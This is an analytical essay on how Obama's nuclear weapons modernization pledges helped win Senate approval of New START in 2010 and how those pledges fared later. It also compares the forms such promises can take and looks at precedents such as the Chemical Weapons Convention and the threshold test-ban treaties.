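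The other $10 billion is harder to classify. Obama had requested the first instalment, an increase of nearly 10 percent for 2011, in February 2010, two months before he signed the treaty. The NNSA had lost about a fifth of its purchasing power in five years, and some of its buildings dated from the 1940s, so there was a case for spending more even without a treaty. But Section 1251 was already law, and the White House knew which senators' votes it would need. Kreps and colleagues note that Obama described the modernization funds as more than he would have preferred to commit.

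In November 2010 the administration added $4.1 billion over five years, which brought the ten-year total to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion. This increase was the part most clearly aimed at winning votes, but it also had other causes. Designers had completed only about a tenth of the plans for two large new buildings when they made their first cost estimates. By November they were nearly halfway through, and the estimate for a plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico had risen from $2 billion to between $3.7 billion and $5.8 billion. The estimate for a uranium plant in Tennessee had risen from $3.5 billion to between $4.2 billion and $6.5 billion. According to Kyl and Corker, $1.1 billion of the $4.1 billion was for contractors' pensions rather than modernization.

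| Part of the offer | Ten-year sum | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the existing warhead complex | About $70 billion | Needed with or without a treaty |
| Increase by May 2010 | About $10 billion | Ageing buildings and warheads, and the coming vote |
| Increase in November 2010 | $5.4–6.2 billion | Kyl's demands, higher building estimates, pensions |
| Delivery systems | About $100 billion | Upkeep of existing systems and a new submarine |

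Obama therefore added at most about $16 billion to win votes, out of a total of about $185 billion. The amount he added for that purpose was probably much smaller.

According to *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif, 2010), General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, told a senator that the sum for delivery systems also did not cover a new land-based missile, bomber or cruise missile. The Pentagon was still studying those. The November update did not change the delivery estimates.

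### Thirty conversations with Kyl

Jon Kyl, who had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999, was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate by 2010, and his colleagues largely left the treaty to him. The White House counted at least 30 meetings or conversations between officials and Kyl or his staff from August 2009 to November 2010 (Collina 2010, *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START*).

In August 2010 Kyl denied that he was setting a price, but he told reporters that what he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He also wanted to see the increase in the 2012 budget, which the White House would not normally publish until February 2011.

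The administration made major concessions to Kyl. In September it persuaded Congress to exempt the NNSA from a stopgap spending law that held most agencies at the previous year's level, so the agency began receiving the extra money before the Senate voted on the treaty. The administration also finished the agency's 2012 budget figures months early. On 12 November Chilton and two senior officials flew to Arizona and spent three hours explaining them to Kyl. The 2012 request would rise by $600 million to $7.6 billion.

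James Miller of the Pentagon, one of the officials, summarized the meeting. Verma (2010), who handled the State Department's relations with Congress, forwarded the summary the next day. Miller sensed that Kyl was looking for a way to help, though Kyl had not said so. The summary lists what Kyl still wanted settled, down to a $30 million shortfall for neutron generators, the small devices that help start a warhead's chain reaction. Kyl also asked about tritium, a decaying gas that warheads need, and about the plants in Kansas City and at Pantex in Texas.

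Five days after the meeting, the administration sent Congress the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010). It has an entry on each of these items, including $40 million more in 2012 for neutron generators and gas systems. It also has a table of the ten-year figures Kyl's staff had requested. Some of this may already have been in the draft, but the officials evidently finished it with Kyl in mind.

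He did not get everything. He and Corker wanted Congress to commit money for the two big buildings several years ahead, so that a later Congress could not easily underfund them. The administration replied that this would be premature until the designs were 90 percent complete.

### Kyl says no

On 16 November, before the update was out, Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could consider the treaty that year, citing the other work before Congress and "complex and unresolved issues related to START and modernization". A senior official later called the announcement one of the administration's lowest moments.

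More money probably would not have changed Kyl's mind. Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, said the two sides had reached basic agreement on the funding level, and Kyl said the administration had probably offered all the money it was going to. The election of 2 November had changed his position more than the offer had. Republicans had gained six Senate seats, so Obama needed nine Republican votes before the new senators arrived in January and would need 14 afterwards. Delay would give Kyl more leverage or kill the treaty. The American Conservative's *Kyl Kills New START* said optimists had assumed all along that enough modernization money would win Kyl over and that his party would follow.

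Kyl reasonably worried that the promised money might not arrive. In the Arizona meeting he had said that both doves and budget hawks, who want to cut spending generally, could threaten it. The director of Los Alamos had told senators in July that much of the planned increase would not come until the second half of the decade. *START Treaty Ratification* (Specter 2010) quotes one of the Republican memo's authors asking whether the administration would "continue to press for the money" once it had its treaty. A bigger ten-year total could not resolve doubts about whether the money would be paid.

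### The turn to Corker and Alexander

Obama decided to go ahead without Kyl but kept the offer of modernization funding. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) announced the $85 billion plan the day after Kyl's refusal. Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, was a sensible replacement as endorser because he had worked with Kyl on the modernization plan and co-signed the memo criticizing it.

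That memo, dated 24 November, asked for assurances from the committees that control spending. Five days later Arlen Specter, by then a Democrat, told the Senate that this was unrealistic because nobody could get such assurances from legislators. On 16 December four senators gave something close to them in a letter to Obama supporting both ratification and full funding of the plan. They were Daniel Inouye and Thad Cochran, who led the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Dianne Feinstein and Lamar Alexander, who led its energy subcommittee. They asked Obama to request the money every year and, if he limited non-defence spending, to treat the NNSA's weapons budget as defence.

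Obama replied to Alexander on 20 December, promising to pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President" and to consider the NNSA's weapons funding on the same basis as defence spending. Alexander had both letters printed in the record the next day (Alexander 2010, *New START Treaty*). But the four appropriators were all senators, and no House appropriator had signed anything.

Some Republicans feared that Obama would limit missile defence to keep Russia in the treaty. The treaty's preamble mentioned a relationship between offensive weapons and defences against them, and Moscow had said it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces. On 18 December Obama sent a separate letter to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, saying that the treaty placed no limits on missile defence and that he would take "every action available" to support all four phases of a planned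 system in Europe. He made the pledge conditional on Congress providing the money and said that new technology or threats might change the timing of the later phases.

The letter did not win over McConnell or John McCain. McCain first tried to strike the sentence from the preamble, which would have meant renegotiating the treaty. The Senate refused but accepted another amendment from him, Corker and Joe Lieberman that sought further assurances about the European system. There was talk that McCain would then vote yes and bring three or four others with him, but he voted no. Kyl also voted no, although the Senate had accepted two of his amendments, one to speed up funding for the weapons complex and one on new delivery systems. As in 1999, opponents secured promises they liked without supporting the treaty.

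The outcome was still uncertain two days before the final vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. On 21 December Alexander, who chaired the Republican conference, announced his support, and Corker, Lisa Murkowski, George Voinovich, Johnny Isakson and Robert Bennett quickly followed. The Senate voted 67–28 that day to end debate and approved the treaty 71–26 on 22 December, with 13 Republicans in favour.

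### Whose votes depended on the money

Alexander linked his vote to the funding most plainly, telling the Senate he would vote for the treaty because it left the country with enough warheads and because the president had committed to the $85 billion plan. He argued that a smaller arsenal must not become "a collection of wet matches". The money was a condition of his vote, but he also cited the inspections of Russian forces and the support of past Republican secretaries of state.

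Cochran signed the appropriators' letter, whose first sentence linked ratification and funding. Corker and Kyl had written that they could not support reductions without adequate modernization. When Corker announced his support for the treaty, he said that it and "all the things we have done" as a result of it were in the national interest.

In the Congressional Record (2010) for 20 December, Susan Collins of Maine says she first considered whether the country was better off with or without the treaty. Richard Lugar had backed the treaty all along and wanted a vote even without a deal with Kyl.

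The treaty would still have passed, 68 to 29, if Alexander, Cochran and Corker had all voted no, but it would have failed if the other four Republicans who declared after Alexander had joined them, since seven defections were the minimum needed to defeat it. Not all of those four were waiting for Alexander. Voinovich, for example, had been leaning towards the treaty in November. Still, the treaty plausibly needed the money to pass, even though only three of its 71 supporters are on record as tying their votes to the funding so directly.

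The Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for the treaty, credited the result to the substance of the treaty, former Republican officials, military support, newspapers in senators' home states, and overreach by McConnell and Kyl. All of these probably helped. The Council's summary doesn't mention money, but a group that wants fewer nuclear weapons has little reason to advertise that a large nuclear weapons budget helped it win.

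### Vote-buying or prudence

In the commentary *Playing Politics on National Security on New START Treaty*, Heritage Foundation fellow Darling (2010) accused Obama of trying to buy Kyl's vote. He cited a Time report that Chilton and Miller had offered Kyl the extra $4.1 billion in exchange for his support, and that the offer would expire at the end of the session. He compared it to the extra health-care subsidies for Nebraska that won over one of the state's senators during the debate on Obama's health reform. Darling argued that the treaty should not need such help if it was as good as the president said, and that money for warheads could not fix its faults.

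Supporters said the money was worth spending anyway. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had said in October 2008, while serving under George W. Bush, that the country could not keep a credible deterrent with fewer weapons unless it either tested them or modernized. He said this before New START existed, so he did not invent the argument to sell the treaty. The three laboratory directors, whose laboratories were the main beneficiaries of the November plan, said in a letter that Reif quotes that they were "very pleased" with it and thought it adequate at the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Linton Brooks, who had run the NNSA under Bush, said of the first increase that he would have "killed for that budget".

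In an article that Reif also quotes, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator from Utah, said that worries about modernization were no argument against the treaty, which let both sides modernize. They saw a political advantage in the treaty because it gave Democrats who disliked nuclear spending a reason to vote for that spending, and Republicans who disliked arms control a reason to vote for a treaty. They warned that if the Senate rejected the treaty, the country might get no modernization either. Gates and Lugar gave the same warning in November.

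Clinton had lacked this leverage in 1999. Republicans had to consider what Democrats in Congress would do with Obama's new plan if the treaty failed. Obama himself could hardly threaten to let warheads decay, and he published the plan even after Kyl had turned him down.

Darling was right that the money did nothing about missile defence or verification. It did address the fear that a smaller arsenal would be unreliable, because each warhead matters more when there are fewer of them. The comparison with Nebraska is weaker, since the plan covered the whole country's arsenal, but it has some basis because the new uranium plant was to be at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the home state of both Alexander and Corker.

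### Delivery, 2011 to 2013

Kyl had voted against the treaty but still pressed the administration to keep its side of the bargain. On 31 January 2011, he told the Senate that he expected at least $7.6 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in 2012, both large buildings by 2020, and significant money for a new submarine and bomber (Kyl, 2011, *New START Treaty*). He added that any cut to missile defence would suggest the administration had misled the Senate. A week later, Obama ordered annual updates of the Section 1251 report, as he had promised Alexander (Obama, 2011, *Memorandum on the Report on the United States Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*).

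House Republicans made the first cut. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011. Six days later Hal Rogers, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a spending bill that gave the NNSA's weapons work $312 million less than Obama had requested, according to Reif's *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (2013). Congress restored some of the money but still appropriated less than the request. For 2012 the House cut almost $600 million, and Congress again restored only part. Reif was defending the administration and worked for a group that had supported the treaty, but the dates and sums support him on this point.

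In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, a bipartisan deal to reduce the deficit. It forced the Pentagon to plan for $487 billion less growth over the next decade and threatened cuts about as large again. The appropriators had asked Obama to count the NNSA's money as defence because they expected limits on all other spending, but this gave it much less protection once Congress had limited defence too.

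Obama's request for 2013, which he sent in February 2012, was the first to fall below the November plan:

| Fiscal year | May 2010 plan, $ billion | November 2010 plan, $ billion | Obama's request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 2014 | 7.4 | 8.4 | About 7.9 |

The request included no construction money for the Los Alamos plutonium facility and delayed it by at least five years. The facility was meant to help the country make more plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Rising costs for the Tennessee uranium plant and for refurbishing the B61 bomb had left too little money for it, and the NNSA expected the delay to save $1.3 billion over five years.

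Republicans accused Obama of breaking faith over the nuclear budget, as the Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget* reports. On 8 March 2012 eight House Republicans, including Michael Turner of Ohio, introduced H.R. 4178. The bill would have denied money for reducing deployed weapons until Obama certified that modernization funding matched the Section 1251 report. Four days later the Senate Republican Policy Committee wrote that Obama "broke his promise by significantly underfunding nuclear modernization". The resolution of ratification also required Obama to report to the Senate on any shortfall and on whether the treaty was still in the national interest. Congressional staff said the report was due at the end of February, but a month later it had not arrived.

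The administration's defenders could answer that Obama had made his promise before the Budget Control Act, and that the November update had described its figures as projections that were not "fixed in stone". Even the sponsor of a modernization amendment had admitted, in the Congressional Record (2010) for the day of the vote, that costs were hard to estimate beyond about five years. Jeff Sessions, who had voted against the treaty, complained at a hearing on 14 March that the delay at Los Alamos would leave the country unable to make the 50 to 80 pits a year that the Pentagon required. A week later the head of the NNSA testified that it could already make 10 to 20 a year, enough for the next decade.

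Some senators who had supported the bargain accepted the change. Feinstein, who had signed the letter asking for full funding, said the 2013 request was more than sufficient. The year before, the House appropriations subcommittee had cut the plutonium facility's budget by a third.

The charge that Obama broke his promise is partly fair. He had told the Senate that he would speed up the design of both buildings and then request full funding for them, but he stopped one of them. His 2013 and 2014 requests were also lower than he had pledged. They stayed well above the May plan he had first sent with the treaty, however, so he withdrew only part of the increase he had added in November. House Republicans had also twice given him less than he requested before his requests fell below the pledge.

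Delivery systems fared better. The 2012 budget included $781.6 million for the new submarine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Nuclear Weapons Modernization Budget*. The 2013 request fell to $565 million, and the Navy delayed buying the first one by two years. Even so, Sessions said the Pentagon had kept its commitment to the missiles, submarines and bombers "with minimal change". That commitment was harder to break than the one to the NNSA because it gave no annual figures for most of the new systems.

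### What modernization costs now

The weapons that the Pentagon was only studying in 2010 have since become the expensive part of modernization. Obama's 2010 plan gave about $26 million a year to early work on a new land-based missile. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* that the Air Force now expects that missile, the Sentinel, to cost $141 billion in 2020 dollars.

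The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that operating and modernizing U.S. nuclear forces could cost over $95 billion a year. Obama's 2010 plans for warheads and delivery systems came to about $18 or $19 billion a year. The real growth is smaller than these figures suggest, because prices have risen and the two estimates cover different things. It is still large, and much of it comes from weapons whose full cost nobody had estimated when the Senate voted.

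The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Donald Trump signed in December 2025, authorizes $5.3 billion for the Sentinel missile, $1.2 billion more than he had requested, and $11.9 billion for the new Columbia-class submarines. Congress still had to settle the final budget in separate spending bills. The act also requires the NNSA to be able to make 80 plutonium pits a year, 30 of them at Los Alamos, and creates a programme to develop new or modified warheads within about five years. In 2010 Obama had planned to keep up to 420 land-based missiles under New START. The act forbids the United States to have fewer than 400, with no end date.

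### The treaty expires

New START's limits lasted 15 years. Russia stopped participating in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing them after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of extending the old one. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, a political statement that either side can drop at any time.

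Modernization did not depend on the treaty by then. During Trump's first term, the Heritage Foundation had argued that Congress should keep funding it whatever happened to New START, and noted that most of the spending would come after the treaty expired. The 2010 plan already implied this, since it scheduled the first new submarine's first patrol for fiscal year 2029. Obama's 2013 budget delayed that patrol by two years to 2031, five years after the treaty's limits ended.

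## Choosing a form that makes the promise last

Kennedy's promise of readiness to test faded within a decade, and Congress began underfunding Obama's nuclear plan within months of the New START vote. Neither president could bind the people who would later decide whether to keep these promises. But a president can choose among several forms for a promise, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo.

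### The forms compared

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential letter | The president who signs it, politically | That president or any successor | Embarrassment, and a harder time with the next treaty |
| Policy statement or executive order | The current administration | Any president | The same |
| Declaration in the resolution of ratification | Nobody | Nobody needs to | Nothing |
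| Condition in the resolution | The president and successors, while the treaty lasts | Congress, by passing a later law or withholding money | Senators can protest, but no penalty follows automatically |
| Certification before entry into force | The president who has to sign it | Nobody, once it is signed | If the president won't sign, the treaty can't take effect; if plans change later, nothing |
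| Statute | The executive branch | A later Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The president is breaking the law, and Congress can cut off related money |
| Appropriation | The agency that gets the money, usually for a year | The next Congress, by not renewing it | Withholding the money is illegal, but granting less next year is not |

No single form of pledge covers everyone who has to act. The 2010 plan depended on presidents requesting money every year for ten years and both houses of Congress granting it. Obama therefore combined letters to senators, conditions, certifications and a first instalment of money before the vote.

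A promise can also move from a weak form to a stronger one. In 1974 the Ford administration wanted Senate consent to the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war. The Foreign Relations Committee thought the ban covered tear gas and herbicides, but the administration did not. As Koplow (1989) recounts in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, an official testified that the administration would keep its legal view but give up the first use of both in war, with some exceptions, as a matter of national policy. Ford put this policy into an executive order in April 1975, which any later president could have revoked. The Senate removed that option in 1997 through a condition in its resolution on another chemical weapons treaty, which forbids the president to "alter or eliminate" the order (Congressional Record 1997). By then the order's strongest defenders were people who valued its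 exceptions, which let troops use tear gas in some situations.

### Biden's argument and the power of the purse

In a 1999 Senate speech reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, Joe Biden presented the six test ban safeguards and called the versions Clinton had announced "merely statements of policy" that could not bind his successors. He argued that conditions in a resolution of ratification could bind later presidents, and that making the safeguards conditions would "lock them in for all time".

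He was largely right about presidents. In 1976 Ford weakened the promise to stay ready to test by rewording it himself. If the promise had been a condition, Ford would have had to go back to Congress or openly ignore the Senate.

He was wrong if he meant to include Congress. The 1999 conditions were to be "binding upon the President", but a president who must maintain modern laboratories still can't pay for them without an appropriation. Congress had already overridden earlier safeguards. Those approved in 1990 included a promise of continued underground testing. In 1992, Congress halted all nuclear tests for nine months through a section of a spending act, and in 1993 it banned spending on readiness for atmospheric tests.

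The 1990 safeguards are an imperfect test of Biden's argument, because the Senate put them in a declaration and softened them with the words "consistent with national interests and resources". But a condition probably would not have bound Congress any more effectively. Treaties and statutes have equal standing under the Constitution, as Koplow notes, and American courts generally apply whichever came later.

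The senators who drafted the New START resolution seem to have accepted this limit. Condition 9 of the final text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic* (2010), commits the United States to fund modernization "at a minimum" at the levels in Obama's ten-year plan, but only as "the sense of the Senate". That wording makes the pledge a nonbinding opinion, even though it is listed among the conditions. The reporting requirement that follows is binding. If Congress appropriates less than the plan requires, the president "shall" report within 60 days on how he would remedy the shortfall, how it affects the nuclear forces, and whether and why the treaty is still in the national interest.

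Congress did appropriate less, and the report arrived on 5 June 2012, about three months late. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the annual defence act also required the report. The Arms Control Association's *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties* reports that the secretaries of energy and defence found that the latest budget request met military needs, and that they asked for no additional money. The report gave senators an explanation, which was all the binding part of the condition required.

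### How the December 2010 amendments changed

Jon Kyl's amendment on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge shows how a demand softens before it enters a resolution. He first filed it as part of a longer text, printed in the Congressional Record. On the day of the final vote he called up a shorter version, and the Senate accepted a third version.

| | As first filed | As called up on 22 December | As accepted that day |
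|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the buildings | President intends to accelerate it | The same | President intends to accelerate it "to the extent possible" |
| Construction money | He intends to request full funding | He intends to request advance funding, including for several years at once | He intends to request full funding, for several years at once "as appropriate" |
| Section 1251 report | Every year, with the written judgements of laboratory and plant directors attached "unchanged" | Not in the text | Not in the text |
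| Failure to fund the plan | A basis for leaving the treaty | Not in the text | Not in the text |

The withdrawal clause would have been the harshest penalty in the resolution. Kyl had worded it as an understanding, and understandings go into the document that the United States hands to the other party, so Russia would have received formal notice that an American budget cut could end the treaty. With the clause in place, the treaty's opponents in Congress could also have voted to cut the money and then cited the cut as grounds for withdrawal. House Republicans did propose the first cut, though for budgetary reasons.

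John Kerry, who managed the treaty on the floor, objected even to the shorter version, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010). He argued that it would keep the treaty from taking effect until the president made another certification. The Senate could require a president to ask for money up front, he said, but could not guarantee that he would get it. He also argued that rushing the buildings might take money from work on existing warheads, and he thought the Armed Services Committee should handle such questions. He suggested turning the demand into a declaration.

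They settled on a condition with looser wording. In the Congressional Record (2010), Kyl assured colleagues that "nothing in this amendment reduces the President's decisionmaking or flexibility". Kerry agreed and accepted the amendment.

Kyl told the Senate that the administration had agreed to a condition requiring the yearly report, but the final resolution contains no such condition. Obama instead ordered the reports by memorandum, which a successor could cancel. The directors' unedited judgements had also been dropped, although they would have given Congress a source of information that the White House did not control.

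The final resolution adds four conditions to the committee's version, covering the two buildings, delivery systems, Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and missile defence. Before the treaty could take effect, the president had to certify what he intended, what he would seek or what American policy was, but none of the conditions required a result. Obama made all four certifications in a single message six weeks after the vote, the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011), in which the passages on delivery systems and the two buildings begin "I intend to".

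A year later Obama stopped work on the plutonium facility. Kyl complained in the Congressional Record (2012) that the administration had offered to put its commitment to the facility in writing and had then done so. But the certification stated only what Obama intended in February 2011. It was presumably true when he signed it, and almost nothing a president does later can break a promise of this kind.

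The missile defence amendment shows that where a promise is placed matters as well as its wording. Its sponsors, John McCain, Joe Lieberman and Bob Corker, put the longer part in a condition, under which Obama would tell the Russian government that American missile defences gave it no grounds to withdraw from the treaty. McCain complained that this statement would not go to the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. He said he understood why the treaty's supporters might fear a backlash there, but thought senators would object strongly if Russia kept part of a treaty from them.

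### Neither side can bind itself

Senators voted on New START on 22 December 2010, Obama signed the certifications on 2 February 2011, and the modernization money was due over the following ten years. A senator who voted for the treaty in exchange for the modernization plan therefore did so before most of the money was due, and could not take the vote back. Michael Turner, the House Republican who led the later effort to enforce the plan, called ratification "a package deal" and accused Obama of changing its terms, according to his office's *Turner to Introduce the Maintaining the President's Commitment to Our Nuclear Deterrent* (2012). By then he could only try to obstruct the treaty's implementation.

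Corker and Johnny Isakson, who had both voted for the treaty, asked for a Senate hearing on the shortfall in June 2012. Corker did not go so far as to suggest suspending the treaty until the money arrived. The headline of the Arms Control Association's report suggests that the more likely penalty was a lost vote on the next treaty. That threat has force only if the president wants another treaty and the disappointed senator is still in the Senate to vote on it.

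Advance funding would have reduced this risk. Kyl compared the two buildings to aircraft carriers, for which Congress may set aside several years' money at once. Congress would provide $4 billion at the start instead of $1 billion a year for four years. Kyl said finishing the buildings would save about $200 million a year in upkeep on the old ones. Later appropriators could still take the unspent money for something else, which was one objection to the idea, but they would have to vote to take it, whereas under yearly funding they need only grant less.

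The president takes a different risk, because a senator can accept a concession and still vote no. Kyl did so within hours, and had told the Senate that modernization was necessary whether or not it approved the treaty. Jim DeMint of South Carolina said the treaty had no chance until Obama agreed to spend billions on modernization, and complained that senators should not have to trade for it. David Vitter of Louisiana thanked Kyl for "real progress" and said he would continue fighting for more. All three voted no, and none had promised to vote yes. Corker voted yes, and said the country would certainly not have the modernization commitments without the treaty.

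A senator or his party also cannot promise to stop asking for more. In May 2011 Kyl and Turner tried to put the modernization pledge into law. "Better to have it in writing", Kyl told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Turner's bill would also have barred the United States from unilaterally reducing its arsenal below New START levels unless the Senate agreed, which the resolution of ratification had not required. Kyl explained in the Congressional Record (2011) that he had opposed the treaty but considered Obama's commitment necessary. As the White House saw it, the administration had made the pledge to win consent to the treaty and now faced a new demand from someone who had voted against it.

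A president can reduce this risk by asking senators to state their terms and their intended vote in public, as the four appropriators did in December 2010. The Senate can also agree before it votes to add no more demands, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It was to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated it, but Jesse Helms opposed it and held it up in his committee.

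Clinton's officials and senators settled 28 conditions in advance and disagreed about five more. On 17 April the Senate unanimously agreed to vote the following week and to let senators move to strike the five disputed conditions, but not offer substitutes for them. A supporter of the treaty explained in the Congressional Record that four of the five conditions required the president to make certifications he could not make by 29 April, "if ever". Approving any of those four would have kept the United States out of the treaty. The fifth would have weakened inspections. The Senate struck all five and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

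Clinton made the required certifications the next day. In *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) reported that the United States had already informed the other parties of a right the Senate was reserving. He also certified, in a document printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, that he had agreed to explore other technologies for destroying American chemical weapons. He could certify these things quickly because he had already done them or agreed to do them. Four of the struck conditions required certifications that he could not have made in time. A senator can use such a condition to defeat a treaty without voting against it.

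Some of the Senate's 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention were familiar hawkish side commitments. In one, Republicans had the Senate state that deterring chemical attacks required a "reevaluation" of American promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997, *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*). In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) called the whole resolution one of "unusual breadth and scope".

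The official documents firmly establish this part of the bargain, but the evidence is weaker on what Clinton gave Helms. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* describes Helms as using the treaty as a "bargaining chip" to draw attention to his plans for reorganizing the foreign policy agencies. On 18 April, the day after the Senate agreed to vote, Clinton announced that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the United States Information Agency would become part of the State Department. The timing makes a trade likely but doesn't prove it. If they did make a deal, Clinton got a floor vote but not Helms's support, since Helms voted no.

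Bunn and Rhinelander write that, to get the vote, the administration also agreed to let the Senate consider two agreements with Russia on which missile defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Clinton had still not submitted them in 1999. The unkept promise became an obstacle to a different treaty, because Helms demanded these agreements, among others, before he would hold hearings on the test ban.

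The reorganization held up much better than most promises about weapons. Congress wrote it into law in 1998, both agencies closed the next year, and nobody has since revived the arms control agency. A one-time change like this needs no yearly budget request, and a later president who disliked it would have had to persuade Congress to reverse it.

### Measuring whether a promise is kept

People disagree about whether the government has honoured its safeguards mainly because the safeguards never specified how to carry them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 study. The study discusses three remedies.

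One way to make the promise last is to attach a metric, a measurable indicator of performance. This is easy when the work has an end point, such as building 450 missiles or a plant that can make 100 warheads a year, although such numbers depend on a nuclear strategy that may change. Setting a metric for research is much harder because nobody can schedule discoveries.

The study finds several faults in budgets as a metric, though they look like an obvious choice. A fixed sum may outlive its purpose as needs change, for example if scientists solve an old problem or find a better use for the money. But if officials can adjust the sum freely, critics may say it is no metric at all. If one warhead develops an expensive fault, a level budget forces cuts elsewhere, and a separate fund for surprises would bring back the yearly fight over spending. Above all, a budget measures only what goes into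 a programme, so spending $100 million does not show that the country got anything for it.

The dispute over Obama's plan supports this. Both sides argued about whether he had requested enough money, when the more useful question was how many plutonium cores the country could make each year and how many it needed. But budgets have an advantage the study doesn't mention. Because they are public and arrive every year, senators noticed the 2013 shortfall at once.

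Another remedy is yearly testimony from the people who do the work. The study proposes extending this beyond the laboratory directors to the heads of the production plants, the Nevada test site, Strategic Command and the agencies that watch for foreign tests. Critics would generally testify alongside them, which matters because most of the officials would have an interest in larger budgets. The director of national intelligence would testify in closed session.

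A congressional committee probably lacks the staff to follow dozens of detailed promises across several departments. The study therefore suggests a permanent monitoring office. Congress could put it in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, or create a new office of its own. Congress could also use an outside body with technical expertise, such as the National Academy of Sciences. Such an office could have reported on the 2012 shortfall without waiting for the administration's own assessment.

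### A checklist for grading a promise

The questions below apply to any side commitment. The last column gives the answers for Kyl's facilities condition as the Senate accepted it, which does poorly on most of the questions.

| Question | A good answer | Kyl's facilities condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act, and have they all agreed? | Everyone needed has signed or voted | Obama and four Senate appropriators had, but nobody from the House |
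| What is the verb? | "Shall", followed by a result | "Intends to" |
| Can an outsider check it? | It has a public number and a date | It has neither |
| How much arrives before the senator votes? | A substantial part | Money for design, but not for most of the construction |
| Who can undo it, and how openly? | Only Congress, by a recorded vote | The president, in a budget request |
| What happens on breach? | A cost to whoever broke the promise | Nothing under this condition, and a report under condition 9 |
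| Could opponents of the treaty cause the breach? | No | Yes, by cutting the money |
| Who checks, and do they gain from the answer? | Someone independent | The administration |
| Will anyone need it in an ordinary year? | Yes, regular users | Yes, the laboratories and plants |
| What did the senator promise in return? | A public commitment to vote yes | Nothing, and he voted no |

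## Weighing the price: verification forgone and weapons gained

The bargain can be bad even if a president keeps every promise. Senators may accept weapons money in return for approving a treaty that needed better inspections, or the extra weapons may do more harm than the treaty prevents.

### Weapons in place of inspectors

The hypothetical treaty used earlier to illustrate the model of Kreps and colleagues shows how promises of military effort can substitute for inspections. The pivotal senator must be 84 percent sure that the adversary will comply before she votes yes. If she is only 60 percent sure, the president can negotiate inspections that raise her confidence, or he can promise more military effort in areas the treaty does not restrict.

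If the president promises enough to raise total American effort from 0.05 to 0.08, the same formula gives the senator a gain of about 0.076 if the adversary complies and a loss of about 0.051 if it cheats. She will vote yes if she is a little over 40 percent sure that it will comply. The example makes side commitments look better than they should, because it assumes a deeper American cut than even its president would have chosen. But it shows why a senator who distrusts Moscow might reasonably accept weapons in place of stronger verification.

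Inspections have a further advantage, however, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat in the first place.

Some side commitments also depend on detecting violations. Readiness to resume testing is a poor substitute for verification, because a president who doesn't know that the other side has cheated has no reason to use it. New missiles and active laboratories protect the country even if nobody notices a violation.

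### The threshold treaties

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 extended the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty to explosions for civilian purposes, so that neither side could pass off a weapons test as engineering work. Both treaties left room for the 1963 safeguards, including underground testing. The Senate still didn't vote on them until 1990, which suggests that side commitments could not always replace verification.

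The size of Soviet tests was hard to measure. The United States had planned to estimate it from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, but the strength of the signal depends partly on the rock around the explosion. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), successive administrations decided that this method could not verify compliance with high confidence and worried that the Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty's limit.

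George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols allowed each country to inspect the other's site for weapons tests above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave with instruments as close as 35 feet from the explosion.

This made serious cheating much harder. To keep inspectors away, a country hiding a large test in an underground cavity would now have to make it appear no larger than about 35 kilotons, rather than 150. The committee estimated that a cavity for a secret 300-kiloton test would take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States might still discover it. Tests slightly above the limit could still escape notice.

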